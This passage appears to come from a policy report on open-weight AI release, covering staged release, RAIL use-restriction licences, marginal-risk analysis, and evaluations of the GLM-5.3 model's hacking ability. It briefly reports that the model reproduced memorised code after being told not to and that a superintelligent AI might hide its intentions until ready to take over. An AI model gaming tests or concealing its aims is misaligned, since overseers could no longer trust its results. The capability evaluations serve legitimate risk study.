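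Tse and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme but leave most of the judging to developers. They sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights in full if even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unpublished until a new evaluation clears it. The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a hostile team could make it do and how much harm society could absorb. Better defences can therefore move a model toward green without any change to its weights. Developers should test a model again when it gets new training data, tools or agent abilities.

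Evidence can also move a model toward red, but this changes little once the weights are public. A cautious scheme therefore has to start strict and loosen later. Z.ai followed that order with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners, then to customers through its own service, and publishing the weights last. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests requiring a similar delay if open models catch up with closed ones, so that defenders can use a model before everyone else can download it.

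Verified downloads look like the weakest of these arrangements. They work for medical data partly because few researchers have a reason to leak it, whereas thousands of people may want a famous model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, warns against repeating the release of Meta's first Llama model, whose weights leaked after the company gave download links to selected people. He prefers to let researchers examine a model's inner workings without putting its weights online. That protects the weights better but makes researchers depend on the developer's permission, which open release is supposed to avoid.

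### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but in an August 2026 essay he argues against trying to restrict them now. People resent even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, he writes, but react strongly, sometimes too strongly, once one arrives. He cites the September 11 attacks, Covid and the Hugging Face break-in. He therefore expects campaigners for early restrictions to use up their political goodwill and still lose, and thinks they should save it for dangers where the first warning would come too late.

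He does not think hacking is such a danger. If criminals use open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments will ban the models long before the internet collapses. Defenders with good models might also cope better than he expects, and he thinks openness has brought enough benefits that they should have the chance to try.

Biological terrorism frightens Alexander more, but most of the people who attempt it are bad at it. The median death toll on Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks is zero. Alexander reasons that AI will make these attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attack with anthrax letters will then kill two people instead of one, and governments will panic and act. He doesn't expect a similar warning before a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was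 ready to win.

Alexander concedes that attacks of this kind are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between a doubling and a thousandfold increase. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. But if serious attempts come once in five years and AI doubles the rate, the chance of one in any given year is still only about one in three. He also replies that hacking alone will alarm governments enough. It may, but they could respond with rules that cover hacking and not biology.

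The small disaster also has to happen before the truly dangerous model is published, since a ban cannot recall a model once it is out. Closed models reach each level of ability a few months before open ones, so their makers could find a dangerous skill in testing and warn governments before anyone has died. But it is doubtful that governments would act on the warning if Alexander is right that people ignore warnings until something happens.

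Mowshowitz also expects smaller disasters to come first, unless the danger grows too suddenly. He is less confident that anyone will respond properly before a catastrophe, and he sees the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in as further reason for doubt. Alexander, by contrast, counts the break-in as a case of the public waking up.

### Who gains from each side

Critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open-weight models to protect itself from cheaper competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Anthropic does have that motive, because it sells access to closed models and loses revenue whenever a customer finds that a free one will do. Its investors valued it at 965 billion dollars in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and much of that value depends on customers continuing to pay. Mandatory tests could also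 help Anthropic, because a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

Supporters of open release have just as much at stake. Mowshowitz accuses the July letter's backers of trying to "commoditize their complements" by making models cheap, so that customers have more left to spend on the chips and rented computers that go with them. Nvidia and Microsoft are less keen to give away their own software. Artzi says academics, including himself, also have an interest because their research depends on open models. He discloses that he works for Google DeepMind as well.

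OpenAI and Google signed the letter, although both sell closed models. Mowshowitz points out that they gave up nothing by signing, and The Decoder reported claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights, so the signatures are weak evidence that the companies were putting principle before profit.

A company's financial interest can explain why it argues for holding back models, but it doesn't affect whether a virus spreads faster than people can make a vaccine. Nvidia's profits likewise don't settle whether open-weight models help defenders. If a financial interest were enough to refute a position, it would refute the cases for both restriction and open release, and governments would still have to decide what to do about the next model.

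A company's self-interest is a good reason to distrust its claims when outsiders cannot check them. When Anthropic describes the dangers of a model it has not released, or an open-weight developer says that its own tests found nothing alarming, the public has only the company's word. Independent testers could check both claims. A company's position is also somewhat more credible when it goes against the company's own interest. Amodei opposed a ban that he admitted would shield American AI companies from competition. Z.ai built its reputation on publishing weights, yet it helped write a framework that would require it to withhold any red-zone model, although Z.ai itself would decide which of its models were in that zone.

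## The case for open release with limits on use

A developer can also publish a model's weights under a licence that forbids particular uses. Anyone may download the model, alter it and build a business on it, as long as they don't use it for forbidden purposes such as harassing people or giving medical advice. This suits developers who want to share their work without seeming indifferent to how people use it. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer who helped write several of these licences, thinks an ordinary open-source licence conveys that indifference, though he admits he is caricaturing it. *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023) describes the alternative as a sense of shared responsibility between the developer and the users.

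Licence terms do not remove any ability from a model's weights, so this position offers little to people who fear that a model could help someone start a pandemic. It is aimed more at harms that companies and public agencies might cause in their ordinary work, such as using a model to deny people benefits without human review.

### From guidelines to licences

The RAIL Initiative, which developed the Responsible AI Licenses, began in 2019. According to a webinar summary in the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the founders worried that developers were releasing AI without considering the ethics, and scandals like Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data influenced them. The first RAILs covered source code and finished software.

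*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues for releasing AI under licences that limit how it may be used. Companies and institutions had published many ethical guidelines for AI (one survey covered 84), but nobody outside those organisations could enforce them. Governments can enforce laws, but they are slow. For example, American regulators sued Facebook in December 2020 over takeovers that included its 2012 purchase of Instagram. Some developers had withheld their models, as OpenAI first did with GPT-2. Contractor and colleagues considered a licence less extreme than that, and developers could start using one immediately. Copyright owners may set the terms on which other people copy their work, and someone who breaks those terms may be liable for breach of contract, infringement, or both.

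Contractor and colleagues showed two ways to write the restrictions, using example clauses that they did not necessarily endorse. One is to turn an ethical principle into a clause. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of AI principles, holds that people should know when an AI system has made a decision about them, so a licence can require the system's users to tell those people. The other is to base a clause on a model's technical limits. IBM had published a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States, and a licence could forbid using it to forecast weather elsewhere.

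Clauses based on technical limits can go out of date quickly. If someone retrains the weather model on Californian data, the ban still applies until the licensor grants a separate licence, even though the reason for it is gone. Luis Villa, a lawyer who has worked on open-source licences and helped write a later RAIL, said on a 2022 panel that a licence "can only set guardrails", whereas a model card gives people the information to make a finer judgement. The transcript is in the Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*. For limitations like this one, a clear warning on the model card seems better than a ban.

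BigScience (2022) applied the idea to a large model, BLOOM, in a licence dated 19 May 2022. The licence drew on the project's ethical charter and on BLOOM's model cards. According to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, it was the first open licence written specifically for a machine-learning model. In August, BigScience published a general version, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, which any developer could use.

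### What an OpenRAIL licence contains

Paragraph 2 of the general licence from BigScience (2022) grants everyone a free, permanent, worldwide right to copy, modify and distribute the model and to license it to others. Paragraph 3 adds a licence to any of the contributors' patents that people would otherwise infringe by using their contributions. A user who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses the patent licence granted in paragraph 3.

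The definitions in paragraph 1 make the restrictions broad. A "derivative" includes fine-tuned versions of the model and separate models trained on its outputs to perform similarly, so distillation doesn't free a developer from the restrictions. "Distribution" includes offering the model as an online service, so a company cannot avoid its duties by keeping its altered weights private and selling access to the model.

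Paragraph 4 deals with passing the restrictions on. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative has to:

- write the use restrictions into its own contract or licence as an enforceable provision, and tell users about them;
- give recipients a copy of the original licence;
- mark any files it has changed and keep the existing copyright notices.

Distributors must pass on the use restrictions, but they may otherwise choose their own terms and charge money. The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model into a commercial chatbot. The chatbot is a derivative, so the company's terms of service must forbid at least the uses that the model's licence forbids. A customer who turns the chatbot into another product must pass the restrictions on again. The RAIL Initiative compares this to copyleft, the open-source technique of requiring people who modify a program to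 share their version on the same terms. But an OpenRAIL licence uses the technique to preserve a list of prohibitions, rather than to preserve users' freedom to change and share the program, as copyleft does.

The list is in Attachment A, and paragraph 5 makes it binding. It has thirteen items, which forbid people to use the model:

- to break any applicable law, or to exploit or harm children;
- to spread harmful falsehoods or personal information that could be used to hurt someone, to harass or disparage people, to impersonate them without consent, or to publish machine-made content without saying that a machine made it;
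- to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, to discriminate against people, or to manipulate them by exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability;
- to give medical advice or interpret medical results;
- to produce information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum.

Paragraph 6 extends the restrictions to the model's output. The developer claims no rights in that output, but users are accountable for it. Paragraphs 9 and 10 disclaim any warranty and nearly all of the developer's liability, so users carry most of the legal risk if the model goes wrong, even though the developer writes the rules.

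If someone breaks a restriction, paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict that person's use of the model, "remotely or otherwise". BigCode, which later wrote its own OpenRAIL licence, concedes that remote restriction is possible only when the model runs as an online service. The RAIL Initiative advises licensors to contact the user first, in case of a misunderstanding, then ask the hosting platform to take the model down, and go to court only in exceptional cases. Its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that the licensor decides whether to act at all.

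It is less clear who else may enforce the restrictions. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) points out that paragraph 4 requires distributors to make the restrictions enforceable but does not specify by whom. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. Mitchell cannot tell from the text whether he can sue the harasser, whether BigScience can, or whether the company that improved the model has a duty to.

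He thinks a stronger licence could settle all this. It could require companies along the chain to enforce the terms and report suspected violations to the original developer. It could also let people harmed by misuse enforce the restrictions themselves. Enforcement would then depend less on one developer's willingness to act, though companies might hesitate to build on a model if any member of the public could sue them under its licence.

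### What the letters mean

RAIL licences soon differed so much that the initiative needed a naming scheme. Under the one set out in the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a licence counts as a RAIL if it forbids certain uses and also requires people to pass those prohibitions on. A letter after the name identifies what the restrictions cover:

- D stands for the data used to train a model.
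- A stands for an application, which includes access to software through an online service.
- M stands for the model, meaning its weights.
- S stands for source code.

A RAIL licence that restricts the data, application, model and source code is called a RAIL-DAMS. BLOOM's licence restricts only the model and its derivatives. BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, kept its code under the open-source Apache licence. A contractor who fine-tuned BLOOM for police work would break its use restrictions, but one who used BigScience's code to train a new model on other data for the same work would not.

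The "Open" in "OpenRAIL" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets people relicense the work and its derivatives, as long as they keep the restrictions. The RAIL Initiative stresses that it does not mean open source. Meta released its OPT-175B language model for research only, so the model's licence could count as a RAIL but not as an OpenRAIL.

### Risk classes and human rights

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), an American research institute, based its licences on the risk of a release rather than the type of thing released. A dataset of health records, for example, could do far more harm than a dataset of public information. *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, by Dumas, Nam and colleagues, describes three licences, for low, medium and high risk, that can each cover a model or a dataset. Lawyers, ethicists and scientists assess how likely a release is to cause harms such as discrimination,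 leaks of private information or fraud, how serious those harms would be, and how novel the release is. Higher-risk releases come with more controls.

The institute doubted that lawsuits would be the main means of enforcement, so it relied more on publicity. Anyone who makes a derivative has to publish a Derivative Impact Report covering its intended uses, funding, energy consumption and sources of data. To encourage candour, the licences limit liability for what people disclose in good faith. They also authorise the institute to name violators on its website. Naming violators is cheaper than suing and could hurt a company that cares about its reputation, but the institute must first identify the violator. It also lets the institute publicly accuse people of breaking rules it wrote itself, so a fair way to dispute accusations would be very important.

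The Hippocratic License is older and covers software in general. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke created it in 2019 and named it after the oath in which doctors promise to do no harm. It originally forbade uses that violate the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Developers accused of imposing their private morality could therefore point to a standard that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. But the declaration was addressed mainly to governments, so a programmer may struggle to work out what it requires of a company buying a database tool. Version 3.0, released in October 2021, came with an online tool that lets developers assemble a custom version.

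Ehmke founded the Organization for Ethical Source in December 2020 to support the wider movement, which holds that "software freedom must always be in service of human freedom". Its supporters think a programmer who gives work away may refuse to help people who would use it to take away others' freedom. Other developers had written licences that prohibited particular uses, such as military or nuclear work. The Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation rejected the Hippocratic License as incompatible with their principles.

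### The free-software objection

The Open Source Initiative's older definition, for ordinary software, forbids licences from discriminating against any person, group or "field of endeavor", so a weapons maker gets the same rights as a hospital. Supporters can defend this rule without approving of the weapons maker, because it lets programmers combine hundreds of open-source components without investigating what each author thinks of the final product. If every author added a list of forbidden uses, the product would have to comply with all the lists, and so would anything later built from it.

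OpenRAIL licences already cause a mild version of this problem. A developer who improves an OpenRAIL model cannot release the result under an open-source licence, because the new model must keep the restrictions on use. In slides for the Free Software Foundation Europe, Singhal (2024) lists barriers to reuse and improvement among the consequences of such licences, and concludes that checking ethical compliance is a job for regulation.

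Before finishing its definition of open-source AI, the Open Source Initiative held a debate on whether OpenRAIL should count as open source. Some participants proposed calling such licences "responsible source", so that "open source" would keep its meaning. The finished definition rules out use restrictions, so OpenRAIL does not qualify. The RAIL authors lost little by this, because they had never claimed to meet the open-source definition for software. A harder question, raised in the Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, is whether giving up the most permissive licences is necessary or worth it.

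Free-software supporters also object to who writes the list. A licence applies worldwide, but its authors may be a few people in one organisation whom users did not elect and whose decisions they cannot appeal. BigCode answers that a model's creators should do what they can to prevent harm from it. Two members of the RAIL Initiative, writing in *The Conversation*, compare the restrictions to the accepted limits on free speech. The comparison helps to show that a freedom can be valuable without being absolute, but legislatures and courts set the limits on speech and have procedures for challenging them. The RAIL members make a stronger argument when they point out that a developer restricts only its own work and that people who dislike the terms can choose another model. That argument is weaker when no comparable model exists.

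Even the ban on breaking any applicable law, which looks like the safest restriction, can apply to people its drafters would want to help. In a country that outlaws criticism of the government, a dissident who uses BLOOM to draft a leaflet breaks the licence as well as the law. Under an open-source licence, the dissident would break only the law.

Vague wording makes the restrictions harder to follow. A critic who used the model to polish a harsh restaurant review could be in breach, because the review "disparages" someone. Contractor and colleagues recognised this danger. They discuss the licence for JSON, a common data format, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and observe that most users can convince themselves they are not doing evil. Attachment A is far more specific, but it leaves terms such as "harm" undefined.

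The strongest examples are good uses that BigScience's rules forbid. The ban on medical advice makes no exception for a clinic where a doctor checks every answer. BigScience presumably meant its ban on producing information for asylum processes to protect asylum seekers from software that flags them as suspicious, since the example it gives is a system that predicts fraud. As written, the ban also stops a refugee charity from using BLOOM to help someone prepare an application. A police force could not use the model to translate a witness's statement, even at the witness's request.

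In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by yjernite, one researcher described a conflict between the licence and his work. He studied linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages inside innocent-looking text, and hoped it could help people evade censorship. BLOOM's licence requires a notice that a machine wrote the text, but the method fails if the text carries one. A BigScience member promised to discuss the problem with colleagues.

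Under the RAIL proposal, someone whose harmless use falls under a restriction can ask the licensor for permission. This could work for a hospital that wants to use one company's model. It is awkward for BLOOM, whose licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, and it makes no sense for someone hiding from a censor.

### Narrower clauses

Better drafting can meet some of these objections. In the licence agreement for its code-writing model StarCoder, BigCode rewrote several of BigScience's restrictions.

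| Subject | BigScience's general licence | BigCode's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden if intended to replace professional advice |
| Justice, policing, immigration, asylum | Forbids producing information for these purposes | Forbids only fully automated decisions |
| Discrimination | Forbidden if intended or if it is the effect | Forbidden only if intended |
| Impersonation | Forbidden without consent | Forbidden for purposes of deception |
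| Malware | No separate restriction | Forbidden |

BigCode also defined "harm", dropped "irrevocable" from the grant of rights and made compliance a condition of that grant. It removed BigScience's request that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which some people had read as a duty to pay for upgrades even when the new version was worse. Under the new wording, the charity can prepare its asylum application and the police can translate their statement. BigCode kept the requirement to label machine-made content in public, which is still a problem for the steganographer.

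Narrower wording also allows more harm. Suppose an employer's screening tool rejects women at a higher rate because of a flaw nobody noticed. Using the tool would break BigScience's licence but not BigCode's clause on discrimination, although it may be illegal and so violate BigCode's first restriction. BigCode acknowledges a trade-off between restrictions that are too generic and ones so narrow that they miss harmful cases.

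The Free Software Foundation rejects RAIL licences however they are drafted. In April 2026 its licensing manager called them nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. He argued that they let developers market a model as ethical while withholding what users need to control it, including the training data, settings and source code. For example, a company could ban surveillance in its licence without letting users find out how the model works. The foundation wants people to fight injustice through public support for free software and through strong copyleft licences, backed by organisations that can afford to enforce them.

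The foundation's own licences impose restrictions too, as commenters on Slashdot replied, but copyleft mostly sets conditions on how people share a program and leaves them free to run it for any purpose. The foundation's point about missing data and code is also fair, but it is a reason to ask developers to release more. A project could publish everything the foundation wants and still forbid some uses. BigScience came closer to this than most, since it published BLOOM's code under an open-source licence and documented how it made the model.

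Muñoz Ferrandis defends the restrictions mainly as a way to spread norms. Many programmers know what the common open-source licences expect of them without reading the legal text, and he hopes RAILs will become equally familiar. Each company that passes the restrictions on can enforce them, as the original developer can, though he describes enforcement as optional.

A norm of this kind depends on people recognising it from one model to the next, and the lists of restrictions have already diverged. Stability AI adapted BigScience's licence for its image generator Stable Diffusion but deleted the ban on impersonation and the duty to label machine-made content, which both matter at least as much for pictures as for text. Another variant, OpenRAIL++-M, is a template with a blank space for developers' own restrictions. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* argues for standard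 clauses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) examines licences made with a generator that lets people select clauses, to find out where they agree. Standard clauses would be easier to learn and to combine, but whoever wrote the standard would set rules for many more people than BigScience did. Muñoz Ferrandis says the aim is not to standardise values, but a shared list of forbidden uses seems bound to do so to some degree.

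## Whether open release adds to misuse

Whether a developer should publish a model, withhold it or attach conditions depends partly on how much harm publishing it would cause. Some criminals use open-weight models, but they also use closed models, search engines and photo editors, so a crime involving an open model might have been possible without it. It is therefore more useful to consider a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do.

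### How to estimate added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Name the threat. The analyst describes who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and an intelligence agency would go about it differently.
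2. Establish the existing risk, which is how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters, or laws against distributing abuse imagery.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The analyst compares what people can do with an open model to what they could do with a stated alternative. If the alternative is a closed model, the analyst has to check how well its safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.
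5. Estimate how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, including with new defences that use AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of using AI to find software flaws automatically. The attackers could be individual hackers, small groups or states. Hackers had long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until it malfunctions, and Metasploit, a free toolkit. Defenders ran similar tools on their own software, paid outsiders for reporting flaws, and layered their protections so that one unpatched flaw would not expose everything.

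For the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether they ran on open models. Closed models were not clearly safer, because security engineers also look for flaws as part of their ordinary work, and a company may struggle to tell which customers are criminals. Hugging Face's staff later had the opposite problem, when closed models treated them as attackers. New defences also seemed feasible. Google already used language models to explain what malicious files do, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

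Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk from this threat was low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Rechecking those assumptions would help show whether the conclusion still holds.

They also used the method to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons had no evidence on the fourth step, so although they were not necessarily wrong, they could not show on their own that open models added to the harm. Several of the graders worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Even so, they judged that open models added considerably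 to one threat, sexual images of real people made without their consent.

The method has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't weigh the added harm against the benefits of a release, and it can't find dangers that nobody has thought of. The result also depends heavily on what the analyst compares the release with. If every new open model let attackers do 10% more damage than the one before, a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor could approve ten releases in a row because each increase looked small. After those ten releases, attackers could do about 2.6 times as much damage as at the start.

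### The American government's answer in 2024

The US government also took up the idea of marginal risk while Kapoor and colleagues were writing. An executive order had required the Commerce Department to report to the president on the risks and benefits of open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the work. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and published its report on 30 July. The report uses "marginal risks" to mean the risks that open models pose relative to existing technologies, including closed models.

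According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the main finding of NTIA (2024) was that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting the publication of model weights. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quotes a passage saying that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". NTIA instead asked the government to monitor the risks and keep a portfolio of possible risks, including unlikely ones, that future open models might create.

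People who favour open release can fairly cite this as a considered official judgement, but it covered only the models and evidence available in mid-2024. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) noted that the report admitted to offering "relatively little insight" into future open models. In 2024, few people had looked hard for evidence that open models add to harm, so the lack of such evidence is less reassuring than it would be after a thorough search.

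### What GLM-5.3 can do

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed most since then, largely because of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety work. It released them in August 2026, and the US government and Anthropic each issued an assessment in September.

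Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, not on live systems. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and counts how often the model turns them into a complete working exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release, is small enough to be chance.

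On a second benchmark, which Anthropic built, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks. Its predecessor GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, the model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Public flaws are useful to criminals because many people are slow to install patches. But a beginner might get much less out of these models than the security researchers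 did, who knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result.

Fasano and colleagues, who carried out the assessment for Anthropic, also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards against such requests were weak.

On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind the best American models on a combination of cyber benchmarks. Some of the American models in the comparison were available only to vetted users.

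Anthropic's results warrant some caution because the company has a commercial interest and campaigns for mandatory testing. But CAISI published first and reached broadly the same view of the model's abilities. It has no model to sell, though it is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor. Z.ai's own warning in August supported that view.

GLM-5.3 looked less capable in a third assessment, by the security firm Irregular, where it completed three of thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

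In other tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Memorised code could make a model look better at finding flaws than it is, particularly on benchmarks that use known flaws. But it would not explain the discovery of previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's experiment.

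### Measuring the lag

An estimate of four months depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber skills was six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got different results from its own tests when it examined GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

AISI first gave every model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI then used simulated networks to test whether models could carry out a whole attack. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.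 AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

AISI measured lags of six to ten months between closed and open models for most of 2025, so a lag of four months suggests that open models are catching up. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses in their systems before everyone has similar tools, but four months is not long for a hospital to do this.

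Price may matter as well. A long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was considerably worse at the simulated attack, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Claude run. A cheap, mediocre model could therefore be more useful than a better one for attacks that try many targets until one succeeds.

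How much harm GLM-5.3 adds depends on what an attacker would use without it. The release might change little for a state agency, which may have its own tools and teams. But it increased what ordinary criminals could do. They could not get Mythos Preview, so without GLM-5.3 they would have had to use the weaker GLM-5.2 or a closed model supervised by its maker.

This also weakens one of the assumptions behind the low 2024 estimate. Defenders still have better tools than attackers, but only if the closed companies admit them to their programmes, and even then they are only months ahead. All these tests measure what a model can do in a laboratory, though, and crime records would be needed to show whether criminals have done more damage as a result.

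### What the crime records contain

The British security think tank RUSI looked at documented cases in September 2026 and concluded that most criminal use of AI so far had involved closed models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* gives examples from earlier in the year:

- In May, Google described criminals preparing a mass attack with a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to develop the exploit.
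- In June, Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malware and to steal credentials and data.
- In July, OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment fraud, romance fraud and impersonating the police.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre found no new techniques, but it said AI had made existing ones faster, cheaper and more persistent. It thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

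The two findings are compatible because RUSI described cases from before the rise. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which suggests a link, but other models came out around then too. Resold access accounts for part of the rise, so open weights cannot be the whole cause. Still, a national agency has now reported attackers using open models, which is the kind of evidence that Kapoor and colleagues could not find in 2024.

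The earlier records probably also undercount misuse of open models. All three of RUSI's examples come from companies that sell closed models and can watch how customers use them. The developer of an open model cannot see how people use it after they download it.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company that specialises in hosting models knows which one its customers are running and could help the developer watch for abuse. A general cloud company may only know that a customer has rented some chips. If the model is on a criminal's own computer, probably nobody will find out how it is being used unless the police seize the computer. Victims can't help much either, because a scam email usually contains nothing that identifies the model that wrote it.

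Uneven detection could greatly distort the records of AI crime. Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and another 1,000 use open ones. If the closed-model companies catch one in ten of their criminal users, while the police identify one in a hundred of the others, the records would contain 100 cases with closed models and 10 with open ones. A reader would conclude that closed models were involved in 91% of AI crime, when the true figure is half.

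Nobody knows the detection rates, so it would be just as wrong to assume a huge number of undetected cases. Criminals have good reasons to prefer closed models, which are more capable and don't require expensive hardware. Many of them may not mind losing an account if they can easily open another. The records show that closed services haven't kept criminals out, so the fair comparison for an open model is a closed model with imperfect safeguards.

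Fraud shows why it is hard to tell how much open release adds to misuse. Even fairly old models can write the fluent, persuasive messages that scammers need. If ChatGPT works well enough for a scam network until OpenAI notices and blocks it, the main advantage of an open model is that the network can keep going without interruption. That could matter a lot to a large operation, but there is little evidence of how many scam networks have switched to open models.

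### Biology

Crime records are even less useful for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare. Researchers have instead tried to measure whether a model makes people better at the work an attack requires. Early studies tested whether models gave people information they couldn't otherwise get. Kapoor and colleagues cite one that found an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. Two others found that language models did not significantly improve access to dangerous information compared with an internet search. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to carry out difficult laboratory work.

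*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested the laboratory work directly. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and half studied a biological science. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 participants could also use language models. Both groups had 39 sessions in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together resembled producing a virus.

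Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference. The groups stayed reasonably separate, since only four people in the internet group reported using AI tools. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

However, so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The results for individual tasks suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, although that difference could also be due to chance. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a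 plausible range from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is also reassuring about the open-weight models of that time, since they were generally weaker than the best closed ones. It can't settle the question for models released since. Today's open models are far more capable than any the participants used and might give better advice when an experiment fails. People may also have become better at asking for that advice.

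The participants were also beginners. Anthropic was thinking of states with moderate resources when it admitted that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping weapons programmes. A trained biologist stuck on one step might gain more from a model than an undergraduate who struggles with all of them, or might gain less, having less to learn. Trials with current models and more experienced people would help to answer this, and testing an open model with its safeguards removed would come closest to measuring how much a release adds to misuse. Such a trial would need careful security, since people could learn from a positive result what to try.

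### Sexual images of real people

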